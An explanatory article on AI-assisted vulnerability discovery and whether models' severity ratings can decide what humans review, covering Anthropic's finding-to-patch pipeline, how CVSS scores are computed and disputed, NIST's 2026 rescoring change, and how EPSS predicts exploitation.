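# Can AI models be trusted to rate the severity of the vulnerabilities they find?

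## How a severity rating decides what a human looks at

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its owners never intended, such as run the attacker's code, reveal private data or crash. Whoever finds one normally reports it privately to the maintainer, the person or team responsible for the software. The maintainer then releases a fix, or patch, before the details become public. Reports often arrive faster than security teams can handle them, so the teams triage them, which means sorting them by validity and urgency and dealing with the most urgent first. They judge urgency largely by a severity rating, an estimate of how much harm the flaw could do if an attacker exploited it, usually on a scale of low, medium, high and critical.

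Finding vulnerabilities was the slow step until 2025 and 2026, when large language models became good at it. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. The models also rate the severity of what they find. Because they produce far more findings than people can check, these ratings increasingly determine which ones a person reads.

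### From finding to patch

The fullest public record of the process is Anthropic's dashboard of the vulnerabilities its Claude models have found in open-source software (Anthropic, 2026). The dashboard covers findings from November 2025 onward, including those from Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026 and at first released only to selected partners.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search in which Claude first ranks a project's files from 1 to 5 by how likely each is to contain an interesting bug. A file of constants gets a 1, and code that parses raw data from the internet gets a 5. Separate copies of the model then take one file each, starting with the highest-ranked. Each copy reads the source code in an isolated container, forms a hypothesis about a flaw and runs the program to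 test it. If it finds a bug, it writes a report with a proof of concept, which is an input or a piece of code that triggers the flaw. Another copy then checks whether the reported bug is "real and interesting". This check removes bugs that are technically valid but would matter to almost nobody, so a model has already judged a finding's importance once before any person sees it.

Claude assigns a severity rating when it first analyses a finding, before any outside review, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Anthropic has engaged six outside security firms to review findings and sends them the most severe ones first. A firm reproduces the bug, decides whether it is real, assigns its own severity rating and writes a report. Someone also checks whether a fix already exists before the report goes out, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress update from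 May. The maintainer may then rate the flaw a third time, release a patch and publish an advisory, often under a CVE number, the public identifier for a known vulnerability.

Anthropic sends other findings directly to the maintainer instead of through the firms, in some cases because the maintainer asked for them unchecked. Projects can also enrol in Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, which sends them the model's reports as soon as a scan ends, with no human review.

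Claude found a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, on 28 March 2026 and rated its severity high. The review firm Calif confirmed the flaw and gave it the same rating. Anthropic's public card for the finding, *ANT-2026-AYWQW7P2 · openssl/openssl*, dates the report to the maintainer to 28 May and the patch to 8 June, and lists the maintainer's rating as critical. However, OpenSSL (2026), in an advisory of 9 June, dated the report to 27 April and rated the flaw high. Even on the earlier date, a month passed between discovery and report, and users waited another six weeks for a fix. A finding in wolfSSL, a smaller encryption library, moved much faster. Claude, Calif and the maintainer all rated it high. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-KNXJMVYC · wolfssl/wolfssl*, it entered the record on 29 March and was reported to the maintainer on 5 April. The fixed version came out on 8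 April, according to a notice on Openwall (2026), a security mailing-list site.

Most findings get nowhere near a patch. These were the dashboard's counts on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude models proposed a candidate | 37,966 |
| A review firm examined it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirmed it as valid | 6,009 |
| The maintainer received a report | 5,087 |
| The maintainer acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
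| The maintainer released a patch | 629 |

Only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports came from the 6,009 findings that the review firms had confirmed. Anthropic sent the other 3,225, or 63%, directly to maintainers, and warns that they may contain false positives. No firm had rated those findings, so maintainers had only Claude's rating to go on. More than 4,000 of the confirmed findings had not led to a report. Some will never need one, because Anthropic counts a bug as valid even if somebody else has already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. Anthropic attributes others to a lack of capacity. Maintainers are short of capacity too, and by May some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

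The backlog is growing. In early October, Anthropic had over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and had reviewed about 6,000. By 2 November, it had nearly 9,000 more candidates but had reviewed only a few hundred more. Roughly 28,000 candidates had not reached a review firm or a maintainer by then.

Firms examine one candidate in six, and the choice depends largely on Claude's severity rating. In May, Claude rated 27% of its open-source candidates (6,202 of 23,019) high or critical. In November, Anthropic published a comparison of ratings for 1,868 findings that the firms had reviewed, and Claude had rated 77% of those high or critical. The higher share is consistent with a policy of sending severe findings first. However, the difference may overstate how strongly the rating affects which findings get reviewed, because the comparison covers only findings in Anthropic's public ledger, which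 lists those it has reported or plans to report.

The rating also affects how soon a flaw is made public. For reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows 30 days before publication for high and critical flaws and 45 days for the rest. If Anthropic and a maintainer disagree on severity, Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer. A flaw that attackers are already using gets seven days whatever its rating. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the old limit of 90 days was cut because a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to turn up in another model's search. A finding that waits in the queue because of a low rating runs the same risk. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 published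 findings that maintainers had already patched before Anthropic reported them. Rediscovery was harmless in those cases because the flaws had been fixed.

### Validity, severity, exploitability, likelihood and local risk

People do not always use a severity rating such as "high" to answer the same question.

Validity is whether the bug exists. For memory errors, where a program reads or writes memory it should not touch, software can largely confirm this. A tool called AddressSanitizer detects the faulty access as the program runs. When Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs from an earlier model, all 112 proved real. Logic errors, however, often cause no crash. According to the card for the wolfSSL finding above, Claude identified the flaw by analysing the code, and nobody had yet reproduced it by running the program. Calif still judged it a true positive. Other bugs are real but have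 no security consequence. Garrity reports that the maintainer of curl, a common tool for transferring data, reviewed five findings from Mythos Preview and judged three to be false, one an ordinary bug and one a vulnerability.

Severity is how much harm a real vulnerability could do if someone exploited it, and exploitability is whether, and how easily, an attacker could do so. In practice, raters mix the two. Claude found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that decodes video, that lets a crafted file make the program write a few bytes outside its proper memory and crash. Carlini and colleagues did not consider it critical, partly because it would be difficult to turn into a working attack. Similarly, OpenSSL's June advisory describes a bug that could let a program write several gigabytes past the end of a block of memory, possibly allowing an attacker to run code. Judged only by that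 worst outcome, the bug would have been rated much higher, but OpenSSL rated it low because triggering it takes an application that uses certain functions in an unusual way and accepts half a gigabyte or more of input from the attacker.

Exploitation likelihood is the probability that attackers will use a vulnerability within a stated period. It can be tiny even for a severe and demonstrably exploitable flaw, such as CVE-2026-5194, also in wolfSSL. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl* records that Claude and the maintainer both rated it critical, with no review firm in between. Mythos Preview also built an exploit that would let an attacker forge certificates and so host a convincing copy of a bank's website. MITRE's *CVE-2026-5194* (2026), the official record, lists the flaw with a score of 9.3 out of 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In the same record,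 a 21 April assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists exploitation as "none". Snyk's *Improper Certificate Validation Affecting wolfssl package* (2026) showed a probability of 0.02% from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a statistical model that estimates exploitation likelihood for published CVEs. EPSS figures change daily, and this one may have risen since. At that moment, the flaw would have been near the top of a list sorted by severity and near the bottom of one sorted by likelihood.

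Local risk is the risk a flaw poses to one particular deployment. The wolfSSL developers recommended the update for builds that verify certificates and enable a particular combination of signature methods. The OpenSSL flaw that Claude found affects applications that process signed messages with the PKCS#7 functions, but not those that use the CMS functions instead. A company whose software uses only CMS can leave that "high" flaw for its next routine update. A model that sees only the library's source code cannot know which company it is rating for. Anthropic also acknowledges that project maintainers often apply their own severity rules, which Claude does not have when it rates a flaw.

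When two raters disagree, their labels don't show which of these questions they answered differently. Garrity criticises Anthropic because its ledger omits the component judgements behind each rating. Some tools answer at least two of the questions separately. Claude Security, Anthropic's commercial scanner, rates confidence that a vulnerability is real separately from severity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Security for AI Vulnerability Scanning*.

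### Measuring the errors of a cutoff

A severity cutoff sends a finding to a human only if its rating reaches a set level. Suppose a scan produces ten findings, and a careful expert with unlimited time would rate four of them high or critical. Three imaginary models, A, B and C, each rate these findings. For each model, a reviewer reads only the findings it rates high or critical.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
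|---|---|---|---|
| Findings the reviewer reads | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| Severe findings among them | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Severe findings nobody reads | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Precision | 3/5 = 60% | 1/1 = 100% | 4/7 = 57% |
| Recall | 3/4 = 75% | 1/4 = 25% | 4/4 = 100% |
| False omission rate | 1/5 = 20% | 3/9 = 33% | 0/3 = 0% |
| Accuracy | 7/10 = 70% | 7/10 = 70% | 7/10 = 70% |

Precision is the share of findings rated above the cutoff that belong there. Recall is the share of findings belonging above the cutoff that are rated above it. The false omission rate is the share of findings rated below the cutoff that belong above it. Accuracy is the share of all findings placed on the correct side of the cutoff. The three models have equal accuracy, but Model B puts three of the four severe flaws below the cutoff, where the reviewer won't see them. Model C puts none of them there, but gives the reviewer three findings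 that didn't need reading.

When a model states probabilities instead of labels, its calibration is how closely those probabilities match how often findings turn out to be severe. If a well-calibrated model gives many findings a 70% chance of being severe, about 70% of them should be. Good calibration alone does not make a model useful for triage. A model that gave all ten findings a 40% chance would be perfectly calibrated on this set, since four of the ten are severe, but it would not help anyone choose which to read.

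When a model rates a minor bug too high, a reviewer spends some hours on it and corrects the rating. If this happens often, it wastes a lot of time and delays the review of severe findings. When a model rates a severe flaw below the cutoff for review, nobody opens it, so the rating goes uncorrected and the flaw stays in the software until someone else finds it, possibly an attacker. Ordinary review therefore reveals the model's precision, but its recall and false omission rate stay unknown until someone examines findings from below the cutoff.

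In April, Anthropic reported 89% agreement between Claude's severity ratings and its contractors', but that figure doesn't settle whether the ratings can be trusted to decide what a human reviews. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* called the number impressive but incomplete because it came without a count of how often the model flagged sound code. Exact agreement also treats every mismatch as equally serious. A disagreement between critical and high, where either rating would send the finding to a reviewer, counts as much as a severe flaw that the model marked low.

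How much under-rating a team can accept depends on how much harm a missed flaw would do. A finding below the cutoff is worth reading when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that the finding is severe, *L* is the loss if a severe finding goes unread and *c* is the work needed to read it. If a review takes one day of work and missing a severe flaw causes a loss equivalent to fifty, the break-even *p* is 2%. Model A's false omission rate of 20% is ten times that. A team whose software never handles data from strangers might put the loss at three days, which raises the break-even *p* to about 33%, so it could use the same model with the same cutoff.

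## How CVSS produces a score, and why trained people disagree about it

CVSS is the most widely used standard for rating the severity of vulnerabilities. It is maintained by FIRST, an international association of security teams. To score a vulnerability, a person answers eight multiple-choice questions, called metrics, and a fixed formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Two people who score the same vulnerability are supposed to get the same result, whoever employs them. They often don't, because they answer the questions differently.

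The result is the base score, which FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* defines as the severity that follows from a flaw's own characteristics, assuming "the reasonable worst case impact across different deployed environments". Optional scores adjust the base score for circumstances that change over time or for one organisation's systems.

### From eight answers to a score

These are the metrics of version 3.1, with the weights that Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, list for each answer:

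| Metric | What the rater decides | Answers and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How close the attacker has to be | Network 0.85, Adjacent network 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether the attack needs special preparation or conditions | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker must already have | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 (Low 0.68 and High 0.5 if Scope is Changed) |
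| User Interaction (UI) | Whether another person has to do something | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the damage can cross a security boundary | Unchanged or Changed (selects the formula) |
| Confidentiality (C) | How much information the attacker can read | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Integrity (I) | How much the attacker can alter | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Availability (A) | How far the attacker can disrupt the service | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

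The calculation, set out in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, has five steps:

1. Combine the three kinds of damage into a sub-score, ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A). Each further kind of damage adds less than the one before. One High gives 0.56, two give 0.81 and three give 0.91.
2. Convert the sub-score into impact. If Scope is Unchanged, Impact = 6.42 × ISS. If it is Changed, Impact = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15.
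3. Calculate Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI.
4. Add impact and exploitability, multiply the sum by 1.08 if Scope is Changed, and cap the result at 10. A flaw with no impact scores 0 regardless of its exploitability.
5. Round up to one decimal place.

Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 to 10.0 critical.

One answer can change a score considerably. CVE-2022-36446, a flaw in the web-based server administration tool Webmin, lets an attacker run commands on the server. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the standards agency NIST, scored it 9.8. *Who to Trust?*, Baines's analysis for the security company VulnCheck, points out that the attacker has to log in first, and that correcting the NVD's mistake lowers the score to 7.2. The lower score assumes the attacker already has high privileges, meaning an administrator's access.

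All three kinds of damage are rated High, so ISS is 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.915 and impact is 5.873. If the attacker needs no privileges, exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887. The sum is 9.760, which rounds up to 9.8. If the attacker needs high privileges, 0.27 replaces one of the 0.85s and exploitability falls to 1.235. The sum is then 7.108. Ordinary rounding would give 7.1, but CVSS rounds up to 7.2.

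The table adds three scores that other answers would have given the same flaw:

| Answers | Before rounding | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privileges required | 9.760 | 9.8 | Critical |
| Low privileges required | 8.708 | 8.8 | High |
| High privileges required | 7.108 | 7.2 | High |
| High privileges, and another user must act | 6.774 | 6.8 | Medium |
| High privileges, and Scope is Changed | 9.001 | 9.1 | Critical |

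A team that reviews everything rated high or critical would see this flaw with or without the correction, but would miss it if the rater also decided another user had to click something. A team that reviews only critical flaws would see it if the rater decided the damage could spread past Webmin's security boundary.

The combination of answers that produces the 9.8 is also the most common in the NVD. Mell and colleagues found it in 9,979 of the 73,446 CVEs that had version 3.1 scores in January 2021, or about one in seven.

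### How well the formula matches expert opinion

The constants look arbitrary, and the specification does not explain them or the term raised to the fifteenth power. They came from fitting an equation to real vulnerabilities. Between 2014 and 2015, the committee that maintains CVSS filled in the metrics for a set of vulnerabilities and gave each a severity level. It then hired mathematicians to find an equation that would put every score in the intended range. According to the specification, some scores still miss their range by up to half a point.

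Mell and colleagues tested how closely the finished formula follows expert judgement. They took the 66 combinations of answers that cover 90% of the CVEs in the NVD and asked 12 members of the committee to compare them in pairs, using their own opinion and ignoring existing scores. The researchers merged the 12 rankings by vote, then found the scores closest to CVSS that were consistent with the merged ranking. CVSS differed from those scores by 0.13 points on average and by at most 0.40. The severity band was the same for 65 of the 66 combinations.

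This is limited support for using the formula. The experts were people who maintain CVSS, so the result shows that the formula reproduces its maintainers' collective opinion, not that the scores track real harm. Nobody in the study checked the other 2,430 combinations that produce a score above zero.

Merging the rankings also hid a lot of disagreement. On average, two experts differed on 22.5% of the pairs they compared and put 14.4% in opposite orders. One expert did the exercise twice and reversed their earlier order on 13.3% of pairs. Another entered every comparison backwards, which the researchers noticed because the results were so far from everyone else's.

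These experts were comparing metrics that someone had already filled in, so they disagreed only about how much each answer should count. The formula removes that source of disagreement by applying the same weights every time, but people can still disagree about what the answers should be.

### How people answer the questions

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, studied that second kind of disagreement. They recruited 196 active CVSS users, who had used it for 6.5 years on average. Each participant scored four of eight real security problems from short written descriptions. The researchers focused on three metrics that experienced users had described as troublesome, and compared the answers with FIRST's published guidance.

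| Vulnerability | Metric | Answer under FIRST's guidance | Share who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, malicious image in a PDF | Attack Vector | Network | about 70% |
| Adobe Acrobat, malicious image in a PDF | Attack Vector | Local | about 60% |
| Banking apps that accept forged certificates | Attack Vector | Network | about 60% |
| Reflected cross-site scripting | User Interaction | Required | 76% |
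| Stored cross-site scripting | User Interaction | Required | 58% |
| Both cross-site scripting flaws | Scope | Changed | about 40% |
| Chrome, Acrobat and a database flaw | Scope | Unchanged | about 60% |

Some of the guidance depends on fine distinctions. The Chrome and Acrobat attacks are nearly the same, since both use a PDF containing a malformed image. FIRST treats Chrome's flaw as a network one but Acrobat's as local, because Acrobat's is in a document program on the victim's computer and opening the file triggers it. Another example is cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run hostile code in a visitor's browser. The reflected kind requires the victim to click a prepared link, while the stored kind is saved on the page and runs for everyone who opens it. FIRST counts opening the page as user interaction, but many raters don't.

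Scope was the worst of the three metrics. About 60% of participants chose Unchanged for each of the five vulnerabilities, whether or not that was the right answer, so their answers barely depended on the vulnerability. One participant said asking ten people gets you "10 coin tosses". The researchers measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which is 0 when ratings are no more alike than random ones and 1 when they are identical. It was below 0.1 for Scope on every vulnerability, and 0.02 for User Interaction on stored cross-site scripting.

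Disagreement on a metric does not always change the severity band. With the other answers held fixed, rating the Acrobat flaw as Network instead of Local raises its score from 7.8 to 8.8, but both scores are rated high. For the Chrome flaw, choosing Changed for Scope raises the score from 8.8 to 9.6 and the rating from high to critical.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of their original problems again, with no new information, and 68% gave at least one a different severity. They changed the severity in 51 of the 118 repeat ratings (43%), raising it in 27 and lowering it in 24. If each repeat rating had an independent 43% chance of changing, about 68% of participants would change at least one of their two, which matches the result. The inconsistency therefore seems to have been spread across the group rather than concentrated in a few careless raters.

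Half of these repeat ratings were of problems that some participants did not consider vulnerabilities, such as a server that reveals its version number. Including these problems only slightly raised the proportion of ratings that changed, which was 42% (25 of 59) for the two undisputed vulnerabilities.

Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference to how often participants followed the guidance. Those who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read them. Together, the participant characteristics the researchers measured explained only 12% of the variation in performance. Some raters worked backwards from the score they wanted. One said they had arbitrarily chosen a physical attack vector to force a low score.

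*The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018) reports an earlier experiment that supports the same conclusion. After an introductory seminar, 35 computer science students, 19 security students and 19 security professionals each scored 30 vulnerabilities in 90 minutes. The professionals had no clear advantage over the security students. One randomly chosen computer science student got all seven metrics wrong for a flaw in the Windows fax software, but reported being confident. With Scope unchanged, those answers give a score of 5.0 (medium), while the official answers give 7.8 (high). A randomly chosen security student and a professional each made one mistake on the same flaw, and their answers give 7.3 and 8.4, both still high.

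People probably score more consistently at work than these experiments suggest. Wunder and colleagues picked metrics they expected to cause trouble, and people at work usually know more about a flaw than they could learn from a one-paragraph description. More than half of the participants said that colleagues always or often reviewed their scores. However, the researchers left the privilege and impact metrics out of their analysis because those depend heavily on context, and Privileges Required is the metric that changed the Webmin flaw's score by 2.6 points.

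### What version 4 changed

FIRST released version 4 on 1 November 2023, according to Red Hat's *FIRST announces CVSS v4.0 release*. The new version drops Scope and instead has raters answer the three impact questions twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for any other systems the attack affects. *CVSS V4.0*, a guide from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, explains that version 4 also splits Attack Complexity in two, moving conditions that must hold before the attack can work into a separate metric called Attack Requirements.

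Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists three values for User Interaction in CVSS 4.0: None, Passive and Active. Passive covers ordinary use such as opening a page, which gives raters a clear answer for stored cross-site scripting. Radical Notion's *CVSS 4.0 vs 3.1* notes that a lookup table replaces the formula, so the unexplained constants are gone.

These changes address several of the problems raters complained about. Wunder's participants scored vulnerabilities before version 4 existed, so their answers don't show whether people agree more often when using it. Version 4 also has eleven questions where version 3.1 has eight, which gives raters more places to differ. In 2026 the NVD was still using version 3.1 to compare its scores with those of other organisations.

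### Disagreement in the public databases

Scores are inconsistent in published records as well as in experiments. *The Flaw Within*, a 2023 conference paper by Zhang, Cai and colleagues, used language-processing software to group 124,034 NVD entries by the meaning of their descriptions. About one in ten entries (12,866) were in groups where matching descriptions had different scores. Privileges Required differed in half of these groups, more often than any other metric. Among 2,234 groups with word-for-word identical descriptions, 528 contained conflicting scores.

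These counts overstate the number of scoring errors. The researchers counted any difference in score, however small, and their method agreed with hand-made groupings only 79% of the time. Some differences also came from wrong descriptions rather than wrong scores. For example, three flaws in HPE Data Protector, a backup program, score 5.5, 7.5 and 9.8 but share one description of a remote attack that runs the attacker's code. Zhang and colleagues read the original write-ups and found three different flaws, each with a fitting score. Someone had apparently pasted the first description into the other two entries. A person or model with only the description could not have told the flaws apart.

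Other cases were plainly mistakes. Five cross-site scripting flaws had near-identical descriptions but scores from 4.3 to 6.4. The researchers found from the text that the attacker had to persuade a user to click a link, yet two entries listed User Interaction as None.

Organisations also often disagree when they score the same CVE. Baines found almost 25,000 CVEs scored by both NIST and another organisation, and about 56% of the pairs conflicted. The other organisation is usually a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), which is allowed to issue CVE numbers and is often the software's vendor. For CVE-2023-21557, NIST's score was 9.1 and Microsoft's was 7.5.

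A conflict doesn't show which source is right, so Baines looked for a question with a known answer. Under FIRST's guidance, cross-site scripting always requires user interaction, and so does cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile page makes a victim's browser send commands to another site. The primary source, nearly always NIST, got this wrong for 1.1% of such flaws, while the secondary sources got it wrong for 15%. This is good evidence that NIST applies this one rule more reliably, but weaker evidence about questions that depend on knowing the software, where the vendor has the advantage.

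NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Mattermost, Inc. as of 05/30/2026* (2026) compares the NVD's answers with those of Mattermost, a CNA that makes a workplace chat program, on 40 CVEs. The two gave the same answer on 252 of 320 metric values, or 78.8%, but the mismatches were so widely spread that only one CVE matched on all eight metrics. For CVE-2026-1046, they agreed on only three metrics. Mattermost thought the flaw exposed a lot of information and altered none, and the NVD thought the reverse. Mattermost's answers produce a score of 7.6 and the NVD's produce 6.5, so a cutoff at high would catch the flaw only under Mattermost's answers.

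The NVD gives a reason for each difference. In at least 17 of the 40 cases, Mattermost rated Attack Complexity as High and the NVD changed it to Low because its analyst had identified none of the complications that would justify High. In at least ten, the NVD raised the effect on availability from Low to High because it found no stated limit on that effect. An analyst who works mainly from a public record can't see conditions that the record leaves out, and often assumes the more severe answer. Mattermost's engineers know their own code, though a vendor can also have motives to score low.

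### The dispute over a curl flaw

The curl project announced CVE-2023-27536 in March 2023 and rated it low. Because of the flaw, curl could reuse an open connection even after a program had changed a setting for delegated login credentials. The NVD scored the same flaw 9.8 out of 10.

Daniel Stenberg, who created curl, discovered the score at the end of May and complained. *NVD Damage (continue)* (2023), a page of notes that quotes his blog post, records that he called the NVD's action "ridiculous" in an email and argued that scaring people this way was bad for everyone. The NVD then lowered the score to 7.5, but Stenberg replied that this was still scaremongering and that the flaw was not high severity either.

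Stenberg argues in *CVSS is dead to us* that no single score fits every use of curl, because it runs in countless different environments. The curl team has for years used its own scale with four levels and no numbers, according to heise online's *Vulnerability assessment*. Gooding (2025), in *cURL Project and Go Security Teams Reject CVSS as Broken*, reported that the security team for the Go programming language had also publicly rejected CVSS.

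The NVD's case rests on the scoring rules. FIRST tells raters to assume the reasonable worst case across all environments, and software with billions of installations will nearly always have a few in which a flaw is serious. The formula also tends to raise scores. If strangers can attack over the network, with no special conditions, no privileges and no help from a user, exploitability alone contributes 3.9 points, and the smallest possible impact brings the score to 5.3. An analyst can therefore rate such a flaw "low" only by finding some obstacle to the attack. If the analyst rates the attack as complex, the same minimal impact scores 3.7.

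Part of this dispute is about what a rating should measure. Stenberg's team judges how much the flaw matters to curl's users in general, while CVSS measures how bad it could reasonably get. That difference does not fully excuse the NVD, which lowered its score from 9.8 to 7.5 after a complaint, under the same rules, so the original score was probably wrong even as a worst case.

### NIST's change of April 2026

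Until April 2026, NIST's policy was to score every CVE submitted to the NVD, including those that a CNA had already scored. On 15 April, NIST (2026) announced that it would no longer routinely add a second score. It gave workload as the reason and called the second scores a duplication of effort. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first three months of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than in the same period a year earlier. NIST added details to almost 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but still could not clear a backlog that began in early 2024.

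Some second opinions continue. The Mattermost comparison is dated six weeks after the announcement, although the NVD may have done some of that work earlier. The change does not help curl, because the project does not supply a CVSS score for NIST to accept. According to heise online, CISA took over most of the work of filling in missing scores after the NVD built up a backlog.

Most other software has lost a routine independent check on the CNA's answers. Baines could find thousands of conflicts only because NIST had scored flaws that someone else had already scored. If a CNA now gives a cross-site scripting flaw the wrong user interaction value, the resulting score may be the only one users see. Anyone can still email NIST to ask for a separate score, but they first have to suspect that the existing one is wrong, and the most obvious reason for suspicion used to be a conflicting score from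 NIST. Errors that make a flaw look minor are the least likely to prompt a request.

### Judging a model against human ratings

Researchers also test language models against published CVSS scores and expert ratings, so the noise in those ratings limits what the tests can measure. Wunder and colleagues found that people repeated their own severity rating 57% of the time. For a rough estimate of the limit, suppose each rating is right with probability *q*, errors are independent, and a wrong rating of a given flaw always lands in the same wrong band. Two ratings by the same person then match with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which equals 0.57 when *q* is about 0.69. A model that was always right would therefore agree with any one of these ratings only about 69% of the time. If errors were spread evenly over three wrong bands, the figure would be 74%.

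Those ratings were harder than average to get right, so the ceiling should be higher for ordinary flaws. It is still below 100%, and a model can exceed it by repeating the NVD's mistakes. For example, a model that has learned the NVD's habit of assuming low attack complexity would agree with the NVD more often than a perfectly accurate model would.

Using several independent raters helps when their errors are random. With a *q* of 0.68 and only two possible bands, a majority of three raters would be right 76% of the time and a majority of five 82%. Mell and colleagues saw a similar pattern in real data, where the measured gap between the CVSS formula and expert opinion shrank as they pooled more experts, then levelled off.

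Pooling ratings does not help when most raters make the same mistake. About 60% of Wunder's participants gave the wrong Scope for both cross-site scripting flaws, so a larger panel would have been more likely to choose the wrong answer by majority vote, and that vote would have marked a correct model wrong. To catch such cases, an evaluator needs each rater's answer for each metric and the reasons for it, so that they can be checked against the guidance or the code.

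## How EPSS predicts exploitation, and how its predictions are tested

Every day, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives each published CVE a probability between 0 and 1 that a network of sensors will record an attempt to exploit it in the next 30 days. After 30 days, the developers can count how many of the flaws were attacked and use the result to improve the model. CVSS scores can't be tested this way because no later event shows whether a score was right, so researchers can only compare them with other people's opinions.

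FIRST publishes EPSS scores for free, but a private company generates them, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS Models*. The scores don't measure how much damage an attack would do, so a critical vulnerability, such as the forged-certificate flaw in wolfSSL, can have a very low score.

### What goes into a score

*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of the EPSS model, but it covers version 3. Versions 4 and 5 use more data and a refined method.

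The model learns what to predict from records of past attacks. For version 3, these came from Fortinet, AlienVault, the Shadowserver Foundation and GreyNoise, which run intrusion-detection systems and honeypots (decoy machines set up to attract attackers). When traffic matches a signature, a known pattern for exploiting a particular CVE, the sensor logs the CVE and the date. An attempt counts even if it fails or the targeted machine doesn't have the flaw. Between July 2016 and December 2022, the sensors produced 6.4 million records, covering only 12,243 CVEs, or 6.4% of all those published.

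The model also needs facts about each CVE that might help predict an attack. Version 3 used 1,477 of these features:

| Kind of information | Features | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | 1,096 | Whose software has the flaw |
| Type of weakness | 188 | For example, cross-site scripting |
| Description | 147 | Phrases such as "remote attacker" or "code execution" |
| References | 17 | How many advisories, patches and other pages the record links to |
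| CVSS | 15 | The answers to the CVSS questions |
| Attack and scanning tools | 4 | Whether each of four tools can test for the flaw |
| Exploit code | 3 | Whether code is public on Exploit-DB, GitHub or Metasploit |
| Public lists | 3 | Whether the flaw is on lists kept by CISA, Google or Trend Micro |
| Social media | 3 | Twitter mentions over 7, 30 and 90 days |
| Age | 1 | Days since publication |

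The developers recalculate the scores daily because exploit code or a burst of discussion can appear at any time, although the vendor and the type of weakness rarely change. Outsiders can tamper with the inputs by deliberately creating some of these signals. EPSS also inherits mistakes from CVSS. If a CVE record wrongly lists a flaw as requiring no privileges, EPSS uses that wrong value in its prediction. Version 4 uses the CNA's data when the NVD has not supplied its own, according to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, so NIST's decision to stop routinely rescoring CVEs affects EPSS too.

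### How the developers train and test the model

EPSS uses gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts CVEs into groups with a series of questions, such as whether exploit code is public or whether the flaw allows remote attacks, and gives an estimate for each group. The first tree makes rough estimates, and each later tree corrects some of the remaining errors. Version 3 went through 65 rounds.

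The developers trained the final model on data from 1 November 2021 to 31 October 2022. They then used it to score every CVE from only what was known on 1 December 2022, and compared the scores with the attacks that sensors recorded through 30 December. The test required the model to predict attacks later than any in its training data, as it does in daily use.

EPSS does not use a CVE's own history of recorded attacks as a feature. FIRST explains why in an appendix to *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a NIST proposal (Mell and Spring, 2025). Although sensors can detect attacks on a flaw, a lack of detections doesn't prove that nobody is attacking it. When the developers tried adding past attacks as a feature, the model relied on it so heavily that it gave a low score to any flaw without a recorded attack, including those that attackers might turn to next. FIRST therefore describes EPSS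 as "pre-threat intelligence" and says that evidence of an actual attack should override the score.

The exclusion is not complete, because one of version 3's features records whether a flaw is in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, CISA's public list of flaws that attackers have used. Jacobs and colleagues included it because past attacks might make future ones more likely.

### What the probability means

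If EPSS is well calibrated, sensors will record attempts against about 20% of the CVEs that score 0.2. A single attack on a flaw with a low score doesn't prove the model wrong, as Empirical Security's *Probability and Prediction* points out in reply to people who say EPSS "failed to predict" a particular attack. The proper test is to group many CVEs by score and compare each group's average score with the share that came under attack. For version 3, the two matched closely across the whole range of scores.

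Jacobs and colleagues also report a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 for an attack, 0 for none). Lower is better, and version 3 scored 0.0162. They call this very low, but a high score would be hard to get on this data because sensors recorded attempts against only about 4% of CVEs that month. A model that gave every CVE a 4% probability would have scored about 0.04. Version 3's score is less than half that, which is a real achievement but a smaller one than a score close to zero suggests.

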